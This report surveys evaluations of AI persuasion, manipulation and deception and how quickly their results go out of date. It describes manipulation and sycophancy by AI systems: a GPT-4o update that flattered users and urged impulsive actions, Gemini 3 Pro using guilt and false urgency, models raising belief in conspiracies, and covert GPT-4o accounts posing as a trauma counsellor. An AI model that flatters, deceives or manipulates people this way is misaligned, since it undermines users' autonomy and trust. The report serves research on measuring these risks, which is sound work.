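# How quickly evaluations of AI persuasion and deception go out of date

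## What the tests measure and how a result goes out of date

A social-manipulation evaluation tests an AI system's ability or willingness to change what people believe or do, including by deceiving them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025), one of the largest such evaluations, appeared in *Science* on 4 December 2025. The newest models it covered were GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. OpenAI had already released GPT-5 on 7 August (*GPT‑5 and the new era of work*, 2025), and 9to5Mac reported that the new model replaced both GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 as the default in ChatGPT.

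How much that matters depends on what the experiment measured and on what exactly has changed since.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion, in the broad sense that most of this research uses, means changing someone's beliefs or actions through communication, whether by fair or unfair means. Definitions vary, however. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of computational work on persuasion, uses the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe's definition, which requires that the effort be intentional and successful and that the target stay free to choose. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) counts any intentional attempt to move a person in a given direction, successful or not, provided that researchers measure a human outcome such as a change of opinion. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon,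 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for giving people reasons that they can inspect and reject.

Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, for example through deceit or pressure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), treats it as a harmful subset of persuasion, and deception as a special case of manipulation. A chatbot promoting a sleep supplement persuades if it cites a real trial, manipulates if it plays on the customer's fear of illness, and deceives if it invents a trial. All three count as persuasion under the broad definition, so a measure of how far opinions moved doesn't show how the model moved them. For this reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy", even though they are studying manipulation.

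Deception poses a further difficulty because the usual definitions require intent. Gausen (2025), in *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK government's AI Security Institute, defines it as deliberately and strategically misinforming a user. Nobody can tell from a transcript whether a system acted deliberately, so a more workable definition is causing someone to hold a false belief, where the system's output serves that end.

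Tests also need to distinguish capability, which is what a model can do when someone prompts or trains it to try, from propensity, which is how often it does something, or agrees to do it, under stated conditions. Akbulut and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a hidden goal, such as winning a participant over to one side of a policy question. In one condition, they told the model to use particular manipulative techniques, including appeals to guilt and false urgency. In the other, they left out the techniques and told it not to deceive. On policy questions, the model used at least one such technique in 30.3% of its responses in the first condition and 8.8% in the second.

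Neither percentage measures how well the model persuaded people. On the same policy questions, both versions persuaded people more than static information cards did, but the version that manipulated more than three times as often was not significantly more persuasive than the other. In the finance and health experiments, the explicit instructions did make the model more persuasive on some measures. A study of how often models manipulate and a study of how well they persuade can therefore go out of date at different speeds.

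### Three kinds of test

**Randomised experiments with people.** Hackenburg and colleagues asked adults in the UK how much they agreed with a political statement, had them talk with a model for two to ten turns, and then asked again. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to a model instructed to persuade them or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

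Suppose 2,000 people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre" from 0 to 100, and their average rating is 40. Half then talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge, and their average rises to 52. The other half talk with it about cooking, and their average rises to 43, perhaps because answering the question the first time made them think about it. The first group rose by 12 points but would have risen by 3 anyway, so the persuasive effect is 52 − 43 = 9 points. This is an average, which could reflect a small shift in everyone or a large shift in a few people, so it doesn't mean that 9% of people changed sides.

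The example also shows how hard it is to rank two models. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin of error on the score of 9 is 1.96 × 25 × √(2/1000), or about 2.2 points either way, before any adjustment for people's starting views. If a successor scores 11 in a separate experiment of the same size, the gap between the models is 2 points with a margin of error of about 3.1, so the successor may be better or the two may be equal.

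The choice of control group matters as much as its size. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared a conversation with GPT-4o to a 200-word message written by GPT-4o, the conversation scored 2.94 points higher. Two versions of the same model scored 8.62 and 11.76 points when the control group had received no persuasion. If one study reports 3 points and another reports 9, the difference may come from their control groups.

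These experiments also usually measure how people respond once they are in a persuasive conversation, but not how often they would have one outside the study. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, assigned 3,160 people to an ordinary chatbot, to one that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up, or to an ordinary chatbot followed by one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much.

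In automated tests, another model takes the place of the human audience or judges the persuader's output. Some tests are lists of requests that a model should refuse, while others run whole conversations with a simulated user. Akbulut and colleagues used a judge model to find manipulative techniques in their transcripts, and checked its findings against 5,401 annotations from crowd-workers, as well as annotations from experts and their own team.

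A laboratory can rerun an automated test on the day a model comes out, while an experiment with thousands of people takes far longer to arrange. But as Gausen points out, automated tests cover only the model's side of the exchange. How well an argument works depends on who hears it and what they already believed. A model can also behave differently with simulated people. In Akbulut and colleagues' work, the model used manipulative techniques more often with simulated participants than with real ones. Automated tests can also go out of date because the judge and the simulated user are themselves models. If a laboratory switches to a newer judge, scores can change even though the tested model has not.

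**Games that reward lying.** In a social deduction game, players have secrets or hidden roles and can win by misleading each other. Gausen's team had 16,000 people play such games with AI systems. The players had an incentive to withhold information if they thought their partner was an AI, so a system did well by getting the secret out of them anyway. Because the rules reward deceit, a high score is evidence of a model's capability to deceive but only weak evidence of its propensity to do so. A model that bluffs well in a game may or may not lie to someone who asks it for financial advice.

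### Releases, versions and elicitation

Each of these tests produces a result about a particular model, but a developer may keep changing a model under the same name after its release, when it first becomes available. OpenAI therefore offers outside programmers dated snapshots. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 Preview (Deprecated)* describes a snapshot as a way to lock in one version so that its behaviour stays consistent, and gives the date of GPT-4.5's snapshot as 27 February 2025. "Deprecated" means that the company has marked the model for retirement. Once a developer withdraws a snapshot, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it.

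Versions of a model that share a name can differ a good deal, so a persuasion score for GPT-4o is incomplete without the version's date. The scores of 8.62 and 11.76 above belong to the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed the two versions were the same size and attributed the difference to post-training, the training that follows a model's main run on text and shapes how it converses, refuses and argues.

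A test result is also incomplete without a description of the elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools, settings and extra training that testers use to bring out what a model can do. When Hackenburg and colleagues simply told models to be as persuasive as they could, the average effect was 8.34 points. A prompt that stressed facts and evidence gave 10.60 points. Having a second model pick the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn added 2.32 points for the open-source models they tried it on. A low score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little to bring out what it can do.

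### Four ways a result goes out of date

A result can go out of date when a newer model replaces the one tested, the developer changes the product without saying so, the test saturates, or safeguards change what the model agrees to do.

**A successor replaces the model.** This is the easiest kind of ageing to measure. In *When Technology Outruns Science*, Gabashvili (2026) calculates a model's age at publication by counting the days from the release of the newest identifiable model in a study to the study's publication. A model counts as superseded once its developer has released a later one in the same line. The old model may be unchanged and still in use. If its weights can be downloaded, researchers can retest it years later.

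**The product changes under the same name.** On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). An experiment run through ChatGPT that weekend would have tested a different version of GPT-4o from one run the week before. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, notes that ChatGPT's GPT-4o had by then gone through five major updates.

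OpenAI acknowledged that change, but many others go unannounced, even on the interfaces that outside software uses to reach a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) queried 189 such access points, from 10 providers, every hour for more than four months. It tracked the probabilities each model assigned to its next word or word fragment, which shift when someone alters the model or the way it runs, and concluded that undisclosed changes are pervasive, for open models as well as closed ones. Such a shift proves that something changed, but not that the model became better or worse at persuading. Changes in behaviour have also been found under a single model name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour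 in long conversations had reversed.

A silent change to a model can make a month-old study out of date, even if the study describes what is nominally the current model. Readers can't tell this from the publication date. *Silent Updates* (2026) notes that this also affects accountability, because the model in a company's compliance documents may differ from the one its customers are using.

**The test saturates.** A test is saturated when its scores no longer separate better models from worse ones. If the best model of 2024 fooled its opponents in a game 97% of the time, a far more skilful successor could gain at most 3 percentage points, and progress would appear to have stopped. Attitude scales also have a ceiling, since someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can move up only 5 points. The old scores remain accurate, but running a saturated test again on the latest model will not bring the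 evaluation up to date.

**Safeguards change which requests a model will carry out.** Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, instructed models to talk people into conspiracy theories or out of them. Several frontier models substantially raised belief in the conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them, so the drop in its average effect reflects less willingness to persuade rather than less skill. This matters because the refusals last only as long as the safeguard, which a user may get around or the developer may relax. Safeguards can also tighten without notice. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes providers that revise their safety policies while the access point stays the same, after which a model may refuse requests it used to accept.

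A finding about a superseded model can still be correct. Gabashvili states that a successor's release is no evidence that the newer model does better on the task in question, or that the original findings are no longer valid. If GPT-4o as of March 2025 moved British adults by 11.76 points in one experiment, later releases don't change that result, but it is doubtful whether it applies to the chatbots people use today.

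## Three views of what an old result still tells us

Researchers hold roughly three views of what an old result still tells us. Some think old results understate what present models can do. Others think findings about persuasion go out of date slowly, because each new model is only slightly more persuasive and because getting people's attention is harder than arguing well. A third view is that an old result can overstate or understate what present models do, since developers change how their models behave between releases. This grouping is an outside interpretation of the researchers' work, and most of them would accept parts of more than one view.

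### Old results understate present models

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, come closest to stating the first view outright. They complain that most work on political persuasion covers "a small set of outdated models", from relatives of GPT-3 to Claude 3.5. In 2025, they and other co-authors found Claude 3.5 no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. When they repeated the comparison in a similar setting with newer models, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, the chatbots were more persuasive than the advertisements. They conclude that recent gains in general capability are making models substantially more persuasive. Even newer models came out shortly after that experiment began, so before publishing they ran a second one that included GPT-5 and Gemini 3.

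General capability has risen. Chen and colleagues note that frontier models' accuracy on FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, went from 1% to 41% between June 2024 and December 2025. It takes a further argument to show that models have also become more persuasive. One possible argument draws on *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, in which Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the models' advantage over champion debaters to the number of checkable facts the models fit into a conversation. If they are right, a model that knows more has more facts to persuade people with.

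Yet the link between general capability and persuasiveness is loose, even in Chen and colleagues' own data. They cite Grok 4 as one sign of the leap in capability because it scored about twice as high on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, as an OpenAI model released three months earlier. But they also rank Grok 4 as the least persuasive model in both of their experiments. General capability may raise persuasiveness on average and still be a poor guide to how persuasive a particular model is.

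Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, make the argument more generally. They audited evaluations in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, and estimate that about half of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" as a category, often from tests of weak models. They coined the term "publication elicitation gap" for the difference between the systems a paper tested and the systems a reasonable reader would take it to describe. The gap can arise because a better model was already out, because the researchers chose a cheaper model from the same family, or because they left out settings such as whether the model could reason at length or use tools. In their invented example, a study of GPT-4o mini with reasoning and tools switched off leads to the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis".

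Such shortfalls tend to push a score in the same direction, and they compound. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with nine shortfalls that each leave 95% of a system's performance intact. Together they leave 0.95⁹, or 63%, and if each leaves 90%, the total falls to 39%. Gringras and Salahshoor admit that this multiplication is a simplification because it assumes the shortfalls are independent, when a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. They also limit what they claim an audit can prove, writing that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth." They reran none of the evaluations, so they don't know how many would come out differently on a current model. They also didn't audit persuasion research as a field.

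Linch (2026) applies similar reasoning to persuasion in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. Linch finds it surprisingly difficult to know how well AI systems persuade today, "or even three months ago", because studies before June 2026 covered only models from 2024 and 2025, and because experimenters hold their models back for practical and ethical reasons. Linch illustrates this with GPT-4o's results on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. Contractors working for OpenAI rated the model's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran GPT-4o accounts on the forum, using invented identities such as a trauma counsellor, and reached about the 98th percentile. The first figure is based on ratings of written arguments and the second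 on minds changed, so better elicitation cannot explain the whole difference.

### Findings about persuasion age slowly

The best evidence for the second view comes from experiments on model size. In *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) had people read single messages by 24 models and found the largest barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size. Larger models seemed to do better mainly because they more reliably wrote coherent text that stayed on topic and argued the assigned side. The best models already did this every time, so further growth could not improve them in that respect, and the researchers expected an "imminent ceiling" on how persuasive written messages could become. They added that a model trained specifically to persuade might exceed it.

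Size added little in conversations too. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much training compute would add about 1.6 points to a conversation's effect. That is less than the 2.2-point margin of error in the 2,000-person example above. Most single experiments would not reveal the error from relying on the older score.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) gives another reason to doubt that new models explain higher scores. Early studies tended to find models somewhat less persuasive than people, and later studies brought the average close to parity. But the later studies also used more conversation and more arguments tailored to the individual, so the improvement may come from how researchers used the models. If so, a weak result from 2022 is out of date mainly because the participants only read a message.

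Some researchers already act on the second view. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that newer models had appeared by the time data collection ended. The researchers gave their original prompts to several of these models, compared the output with the texts participants had read, and concluded that a new experiment would probably not give substantially different results. This check is easy enough for any laboratory to copy. It can show that two models write similar texts, but not that people would respond to them in the same way.

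The second view also includes a separate argument about attention, which would hold even if new models were much more persuasive. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that frontier models beat human experts in experiments, but sees little sign of their influence in the 2026 US midterm elections or in foreign propaganda campaigns. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer for a long conversation, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source. Simon also regards persuasiveness as the "easy" part, and thinks it is harder to get people's attention and harder still to change a view they already hold.

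This would make the age of a test result less important, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a campaign's chatbot messages 100,000 voters and 2% reply. If a conversation moves those who reply by 10 points, the average shift across all the voters is 0.2 points. Switching to the latest model, if it moves them by 12 points, would raise the average to 0.24, while finding twice as many people willing to reply would raise it to 0.4.

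The calculation changes when a system already has someone's attention. Many people consult a chatbot every day, and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues mention that an AI system might sway its auditors. In these cases nearly everyone "replies", so the full difference in persuasiveness between an old model and a new one affects the outcome.

### An old result can be wrong in either direction

Nobody in this literature sets out the third view as a general thesis. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, comes closest. It repeats an August 2025 test of how often models agree to argue for harmful positions. The newer GPT and Claude models agreed less often than their predecessors, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed far more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anyone who judged the newer models by the August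 figures would have overestimated how often GPT and Claude agree and underestimated how often Gemini does. Extrapolating would not have helped either, because the rate had risen and fallen across the Gemini Pro releases.

Kowal and colleagues argue that a low rate requires deliberate work in post-training and testing. A developer that does this work for one release may neglect it for the next, however capable the new model is, so there is no reason to expect the rate to rise or fall with general capability.

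That test measured propensity, which a developer can change quite directly. But post-training can also change capability, as it did between the two versions of GPT-4o. The newer version was more persuasive by about as much as Hackenburg and colleagues would expect from a hundredfold increase in compute, and its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. A study of the older version would therefore have made the newer one seem less persuasive and more truthful than it was.

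Knowledge about elicitation also goes out of date. Chen and colleagues tested newer models with the facts-and-evidence prompt that had worked best in the 2025 experiments. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but seemed to hamper GPT-5, whose effect was about 11 percentage points with that prompt and 20 with a plain instruction to persuade. A tester who followed the best published advice would have measured a little over half of the effect that the plain instruction produced. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues used a facts-and-evidence prompt for every model, including GPT-5.4, in their 2026 experiments on attitudes. If the prompt affects GPT-5.4 as it did GPT-5, even that recent study understates how persuasive the model can be.

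The third view is weaker on whether capability ever falls, because a new model that refuses, as GPT-5.2 did, may be just as skilled as before. An old result may still be a fair minimum for what a determined attacker could do, but it may be badly wrong, in either direction, about what the ordinary product will do for an ordinary user.

### Where the views are compatible

Hackenburg, Tappin and several of their colleagues worked on both the second view's 2025 scaling experiments and the 2026 contest with human experts, which provides some of the first view's best evidence. They report that the models won the contest, but warn that a persuasive system may never reach the people it is meant to persuade. They add that messages usually differ far more in how often people see them than in how persuasive they are, and that conversations like theirs, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, would be hard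 to reproduce without paying people.

Linch also combines the views. Linch thinks that experiments lag behind the models and hold them back, but gives more weight to the scarcity of visible effects in the world. Linch therefore places AI persuasion, defined broadly to include deception and building relationships, between an average person and an average professional. In a follow-up article, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, Linch (2026) rates laboratory performance higher, between professionals and the very best humans, and thinks that AI persuasion could soon exceed any human's.

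Much of the apparent disagreement is about which question an old result should answer. One such result is that Claude 3.5 was no better than a campaign advertisement. It can all be true that today's chatbots beat advertisements in an experiment, that few voters would talk to one for long, and that whether a campaign's request is refused depends on the model.

The first two views seem to conflict more directly over how much each new model adds, but even here their evidence partly covers different things. The estimate of 1.6 points is for compute alone, while a new release usually brings new post-training as well. Chen and colleagues could therefore be right about a large jump between particular models even if increasing model size brings only modest gains.

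### What divides them

The remaining questions are how long the delay is, how much changes with each model generation, whether the tests can detect the change, and whether effects found in the laboratory matter outside it.

If results reached readers within weeks, the three views would rarely give different advice. A preprint can appear that quickly. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, for example, finished collecting data in May 2026 and released their paper in June. Peer review takes longer. Developers can test a new model sooner than anyone else, but relying on them would mean that the only checks on the development of these systems were the companies' own, a problem that Julia Powles, a law professor at UCLA, described in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026).

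The first view requires large, mostly upward changes in results from older to newer models. The second requires small changes, and the third allows large changes both up and down. To find out which view is right, researchers need to test old and new models in the same experiment, because separate studies differ in more than the model.

Even then, a test with too few participants can miss a real change. Google reported no evidence that Gemini 3 Pro manipulated people more effectively than its predecessor. Kowal and colleagues reply that the average odds of changing someone's belief roughly doubled in Google's own data, but that the error bars were too wide to establish a difference. Such a null result gives the second view very little support.

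Outside the laboratory, Tadepalli looks for late swings towards the side that used AI, and Linch looks for unusually fast adoption of AI in jobs that depend on persuasion. Neither has found these signs. But this evidence also lags behind the newest models, because a campaign that set up its chatbot in the summer may still have been using the same model on election day.

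## How old the tested models are when a study appears

Audits from 2026 put the typical age of the newest model in an evaluation at nine to sixteen months when the evaluation appears. By then the model's developer has usually released a successor. Most of the audited papers are about medicine or other applied fields, and no audit gives a separate figure for persuasion, so the age of the models in persuasion studies has to be worked out from the studies themselves.

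### Age in days

Gabashvili examined 1,845 publications that compared language models with each other, with people or with a fixed standard. Of these, 1,622 were journal articles and 143 were preprints. The newest model in each publication had a median age of 474 days, or 15.6 months.

| Year of publication | Publications | Median age of newest model | Appeared after a successor's release |
|---|---|---|---|
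| 2023 | 190 | 246 days | 68.9% |
| 2024 | 497 | 482 days | 90.4% |
| 2025 | 426 | 557 days | 91.9% |
| 2026, to 28 November | 732 | 531 days | 97.0% |

The percentages leave out the few publications for which Gabashvili found no clearly dated successor. The low age in 2023 is partly an artefact, because a model released in late 2022 could not be much more than a year old in 2023. Gabashvili also found papers mostly through existing reviews in the early years, but mostly through new searches in 2026. The pattern stays much the same when models released before 2023 are excluded, with the median age rising from 201 days in 2023 to about 530 in 2025 and then levelling off.

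Between 2025 and 2026, the median age fell slightly while the share of papers with a superseded model rose. Both can happen if developers release models more often. A 300-day-old model is still the latest from a company that releases one a year, but it is two generations behind if the company releases one every four months. Gabashvili cites Trišović (2026), *The shrinking lifespan of LLMs in science*, which found that scientists' use of a model peaks about 27% sooner with each successive year of release. Even if studies take the same number of days to appear, they are therefore further behind each year.

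A smaller audit, *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), found a median age of only 281 days across 40 papers and reports. This is probably mainly because 14 of the 40 were preprints, a far higher share than in Gabashvili's collection. The median was 56 days for preprints and 395 for journal articles. The 40 were deliberately selected, so the figures don't describe research in general. Only 7 identified the model as precisely as a dated snapshot would.

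### Why faster peer review fixes only part of the delay

Gabashvili splits a model's age at publication into two parts:

A_pub = A_receipt + D_post

A_receipt is the model's age on the day the journal received the manuscript, and D_post is the number of days from then until the article appeared online. If a team submits a paper about a 300-day-old model and the journal publishes it 140 days later, the model is 440 days old at publication.

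Those invented numbers are close to the real ones. In the 545 journal articles with usable dates, the median model age at submission was 299 days and the median wait after submission was 137 days. In 77.4% of the articles, more time had passed before submission than after it.

Of the 538 articles in this group that tested a model with a known successor, 494 (92%) appeared after the successor's release. For 398 of those 494 (80.6%), the successor was already out when the journal received the manuscript. For the other 96, it came out during review, revision or production. Even if every journal had published every manuscript on the day it arrived, 74% of the 538 articles would have appeared after the successor's release.

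In the quarter of articles with the oldest models for their year, the models were on average 939 days old at publication, compared with 220 days in the quarter with the youngest. About 84% of that difference already existed when the articles were submitted.

The 299 days before submission include any delay before researchers adopted the model, as well as ethical approval, data collection, analysis, writing and earlier attempts to publish. If one journal holds a paper for five months and rejects it, those five months count as time before submission to the next journal. Peer review as a whole may therefore cause more of the delay than the formula suggests. Gabashvili also found submission dates for only about a third of the journal articles.

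Preprints avoid the wait after submission, and their authors may also test newer models. The tested models had a median age of 218 days when authors posted a preprint, compared with 299 days when journals received a manuscript. Adjusted for the year and how Gabashvili found the paper, the average difference was 109 days. But the preprints were not earlier versions of the journal papers, and the difference was no longer significant in an analysis with more controls.

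At submission or posting, the tested models had a median age of 314.5 days in evaluations with human assessors and 261 days in automated evaluations, a difference that could be due to chance. This is weak evidence about persuasion experiments, because Gabashvili could classify only 40% of the papers in this comparison, and asking a few doctors to grade a chatbot's answers takes much less organising than recruiting thousands of people to talk with it.

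### Distance from the best available model

Models of the same age in days can differ in capability, since a company may release a strong model and a cheap, weak one together. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore measured the tested models' capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. GPT-5 has a score of 150 by definition. A score means little by itself, but the difference between two scores shows how far apart the models are in capability.

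For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor subtracted the score of the best model the paper tested from that of the highest-scoring model publicly available on the day of the test. A paper that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a score of 142.0, when the best available model scored 149.9 would have a gap of 7.9 points. In about 17% of papers, the gap was zero because the researchers used the best available model.

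Across 12,668 papers, the median gap on the day of the test was 10.45 points. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year between March 2023 and April 2026, so this gap equals roughly ten months of progress. Any delay before publication adds to it.

The gap also grew by 4.07 points a year. The best models improved by 12.5 points a year, so the models that researchers tested improved by about 8.4 points a year, or about two-thirds as fast.

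The weak point in this calculation is the test date. Gringras and Salahshoor searched the full text of 4,757 papers and found that only 18.4% reported when testing took place. For the rest, they assumed testing happened 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Only 746 papers reported a usable date and tested a model with a score, and the median gap among them was 3.52 points, about a third of the headline figure.

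The assumed delay between testing and publication matters because it determines which model each tested model is compared with. If a paper appears in December but the researchers ran the test in June, the fair comparison is with the best model available in June. If they ran it the previous December, the best model was weaker, so the gap is smaller. Gringras and Salahshoor found a median gap of 14.84 points when they assumed that testing took place on the day of publication, and 3.83 points when they assumed a delay of 365 days.

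A delay of 180 days is probably too short for journal articles. Gringras and Salahshoor chose it because it approximates the time between submission and publication, so it excludes the time needed to analyse the results and write the paper. A longer delay would bring the gap closer to the 3.52 points in the papers with known dates.

However, the papers that gave a test date are not typical. About 28% of the medical papers gave one, compared with 5% of the coding papers, and dates were more common when the main model came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Researchers who report a date may also choose their models more carefully. The true median for all the papers is probably between 3.5 and 10.5 points, or three to ten months of progress. The finding that the gap is growing is more reliable, because it held for every delay tested and on two other capability scales.

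None of this can be converted into percentage points of persuasion, because general capability is only loosely linked to persuasiveness.

### Why the average age rises by itself

Medicine has the most detailed audits. *Publishing at the speed of a moving target* (Gabashvili, Kim, Landman and Sundaram, 2026) examined 5,343 medical publications and found a median model age of 14.2 months. Newer releases were available for 94% of the papers. The health-related papers in Gabashvili's own collection have the same median.

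For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from PubMed, an index of medical research, and could calculate a model's age for about half of them. The average age rose from 1.33 quarters (about 4 months) at the start of 2023 to 6.08 quarters (about 18 months) in the spring of 2026.

Some of that rise would have happened even if researchers hadn't changed their habits. Suppose ten hospitals each publish a study of the same chatbot every quarter, and its developer has stopped updating it. The chatbot is three months older in each new batch of studies, although the hospitals work as fast as before. The average age may therefore rise only because researchers keep using a familiar model, not because research has slowed down.

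To separate these effects, Bin Tareaf and colleagues calculated what would have happened if researchers had kept the mix of model families they used in 2023. The average age would have risen by 0.753 quarters per quarter. It would not have risen by a full quarter each time, because some of the families in the mix were still receiving new releases. The real rise was 0.329, so the share that researchers avoided by moving to newer models was:

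1 − 0.329 / 0.753 ≈ 56%

They would have needed to avoid 100% to stop the average from rising. With the fixed mix, the average age in spring 2026 would have been 10.92 quarters, or about 2.7 years.

Randomised trials, usually the most trusted kind of medical evidence, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial evaluated a model released seven quarters before the study appeared, compared with one quarter for the median preprint. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this more to the choice of model than to the length of the trials. About 62% of the trials used a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of the preprints. Among papers on families still being updated, trials were no further behind than other studies.

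That comparison doesn't rule out slow research as a cause, partly because it includes only 22 trials. The method also assumes that each paper used the latest release of a model family available when the paper appeared. A trial that began with an early version of GPT-4 is therefore counted as using a later one, which hides much of the delay. And a family that developers have abandoned by the time a trial appears may have been the obvious choice when the trial began, so what looks like a poor choice of model would be partly the result of a long trial.

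### The dates of eight persuasion studies

These audits are only a rough guide to persuasion research. About 77% of the publications Gabashvili audited are related to health, and persuasion is not among the five fields that Gringras and Salahshoor chose. Persuasion researchers can recruit thousands of people online within weeks, which a hospital trial cannot do, but they need far more participants than a study that tests models on exam questions.

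Eight studies illustrate the range of model ages at publication. *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein et al., 2024) and *AI-generated messages can be used to persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai et al., 2025) tested written messages. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), a model talked with people who believed conspiracy theories. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) used debates, and *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) studied elections. The other three are the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the comparison of frontier models by Chen and colleagues, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026), which compared AI with human experts.

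The publication dates for the five studies by other teams come from citations in papers by Chen and colleagues or by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues. A dash marks a date that these papers don't give.

| Study | Newest model tested, and its release | Fieldwork | Preprint | Journal | A later model in the same line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues | A GPT-3 model, 2020 or later | — | — | 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 |
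| Bai and colleagues | A GPT-3 model, 2020 or later | — | Version of March 2025 | — | GPT-4, March 2023 |
| Costello, Pennycook and Rand | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 | — | — | *Science*, 2024 | GPT-4o, May 2024 |
| Salvi and colleagues | GPT-4, March 2023 | — | — | *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025 | GPT-4 Turbo, November 2023 |
| Lin and colleagues | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | — | — | *Nature*, 2025 | GPT-5, August 2025 |
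| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | GPT-4o, version of 27 March 2025 | 4 December 2024 to 12 May 2025 | July 2025 | *Science*, 4 December 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
| Chen and colleagues | Gemini 3, November 2025 | August and November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | — | Gemini 3.1 Pro, by May 2026 |
| Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) | GPT-5.4, early 2026 | 16 October 2025 to 13 May 2026 | June 2026 | — | GPT-5.5, 24 April 2026 |

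The newest version of GPT-4o that Hackenburg and colleagues tested in their 2025 experiments was 252 days old when their article appeared in *Science* on 4 December. OpenAI had released that version on 27 March 2025. It was 46 days old when the last participants took part on 12 May, and between 96 and 126 days old when the preprint came out in July. GPT-5 came out on 7 August, when the tested version was 133 days old.

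The preprint therefore came out between one and five weeks before the successor, and the journal article came out 17 weeks after it. The same experiments covered OpenAI's current models when the preprint appeared in July, but not by the time *Science* published them. The article's lag of 252 days was still only half the median for journal articles in Gabashvili's audit, which was 504.5 days.

More than half of the 252 days came after the preprint, whereas in most of the articles Gabashvili examined, more of the delay came before submission. A team that works this fast can avoid most of the delay by posting a preprint before the journal publishes the article.

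The figure of 252 days also depends on knowing the exact version of the model. An auditor who saw only the name "GPT-4o" and counted from OpenAI's first release of it on 13 May 2024 would put its age at 570 days. The same article also contains results for the version of 6 August 2024, which was 485 days old when the article appeared. Findings in a single paper can therefore differ widely in age, and an audit that dates the paper by its newest model records only the lowest age.

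Readers of a summary may not learn any of these dates. *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary that the UK's AI Security Institute published on the same day as the *Science* article, refers to 19 models without naming any. It also doesn't mention that OpenAI had released GPT-5 four months earlier.

The two studies from 2026 reached readers faster. Gemini 3 was about four months old when Chen and colleagues posted their preprint. But they also tested GPT-5, which already had a successor. They used that successor, GPT-5.2, to rate the tested models' conversations with participants.

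For their contest between AI and human experts, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran four experiments over seven months, with a selection tournament, coaching sessions and professional fundraisers. GPT-5.5 came out 19 days before the fieldwork ended. They posted their results within weeks of finishing, but the study was still behind the newest models. A team that runs experiments in sequence can add new models along the way, as they did, but the earlier experiments will not include them.

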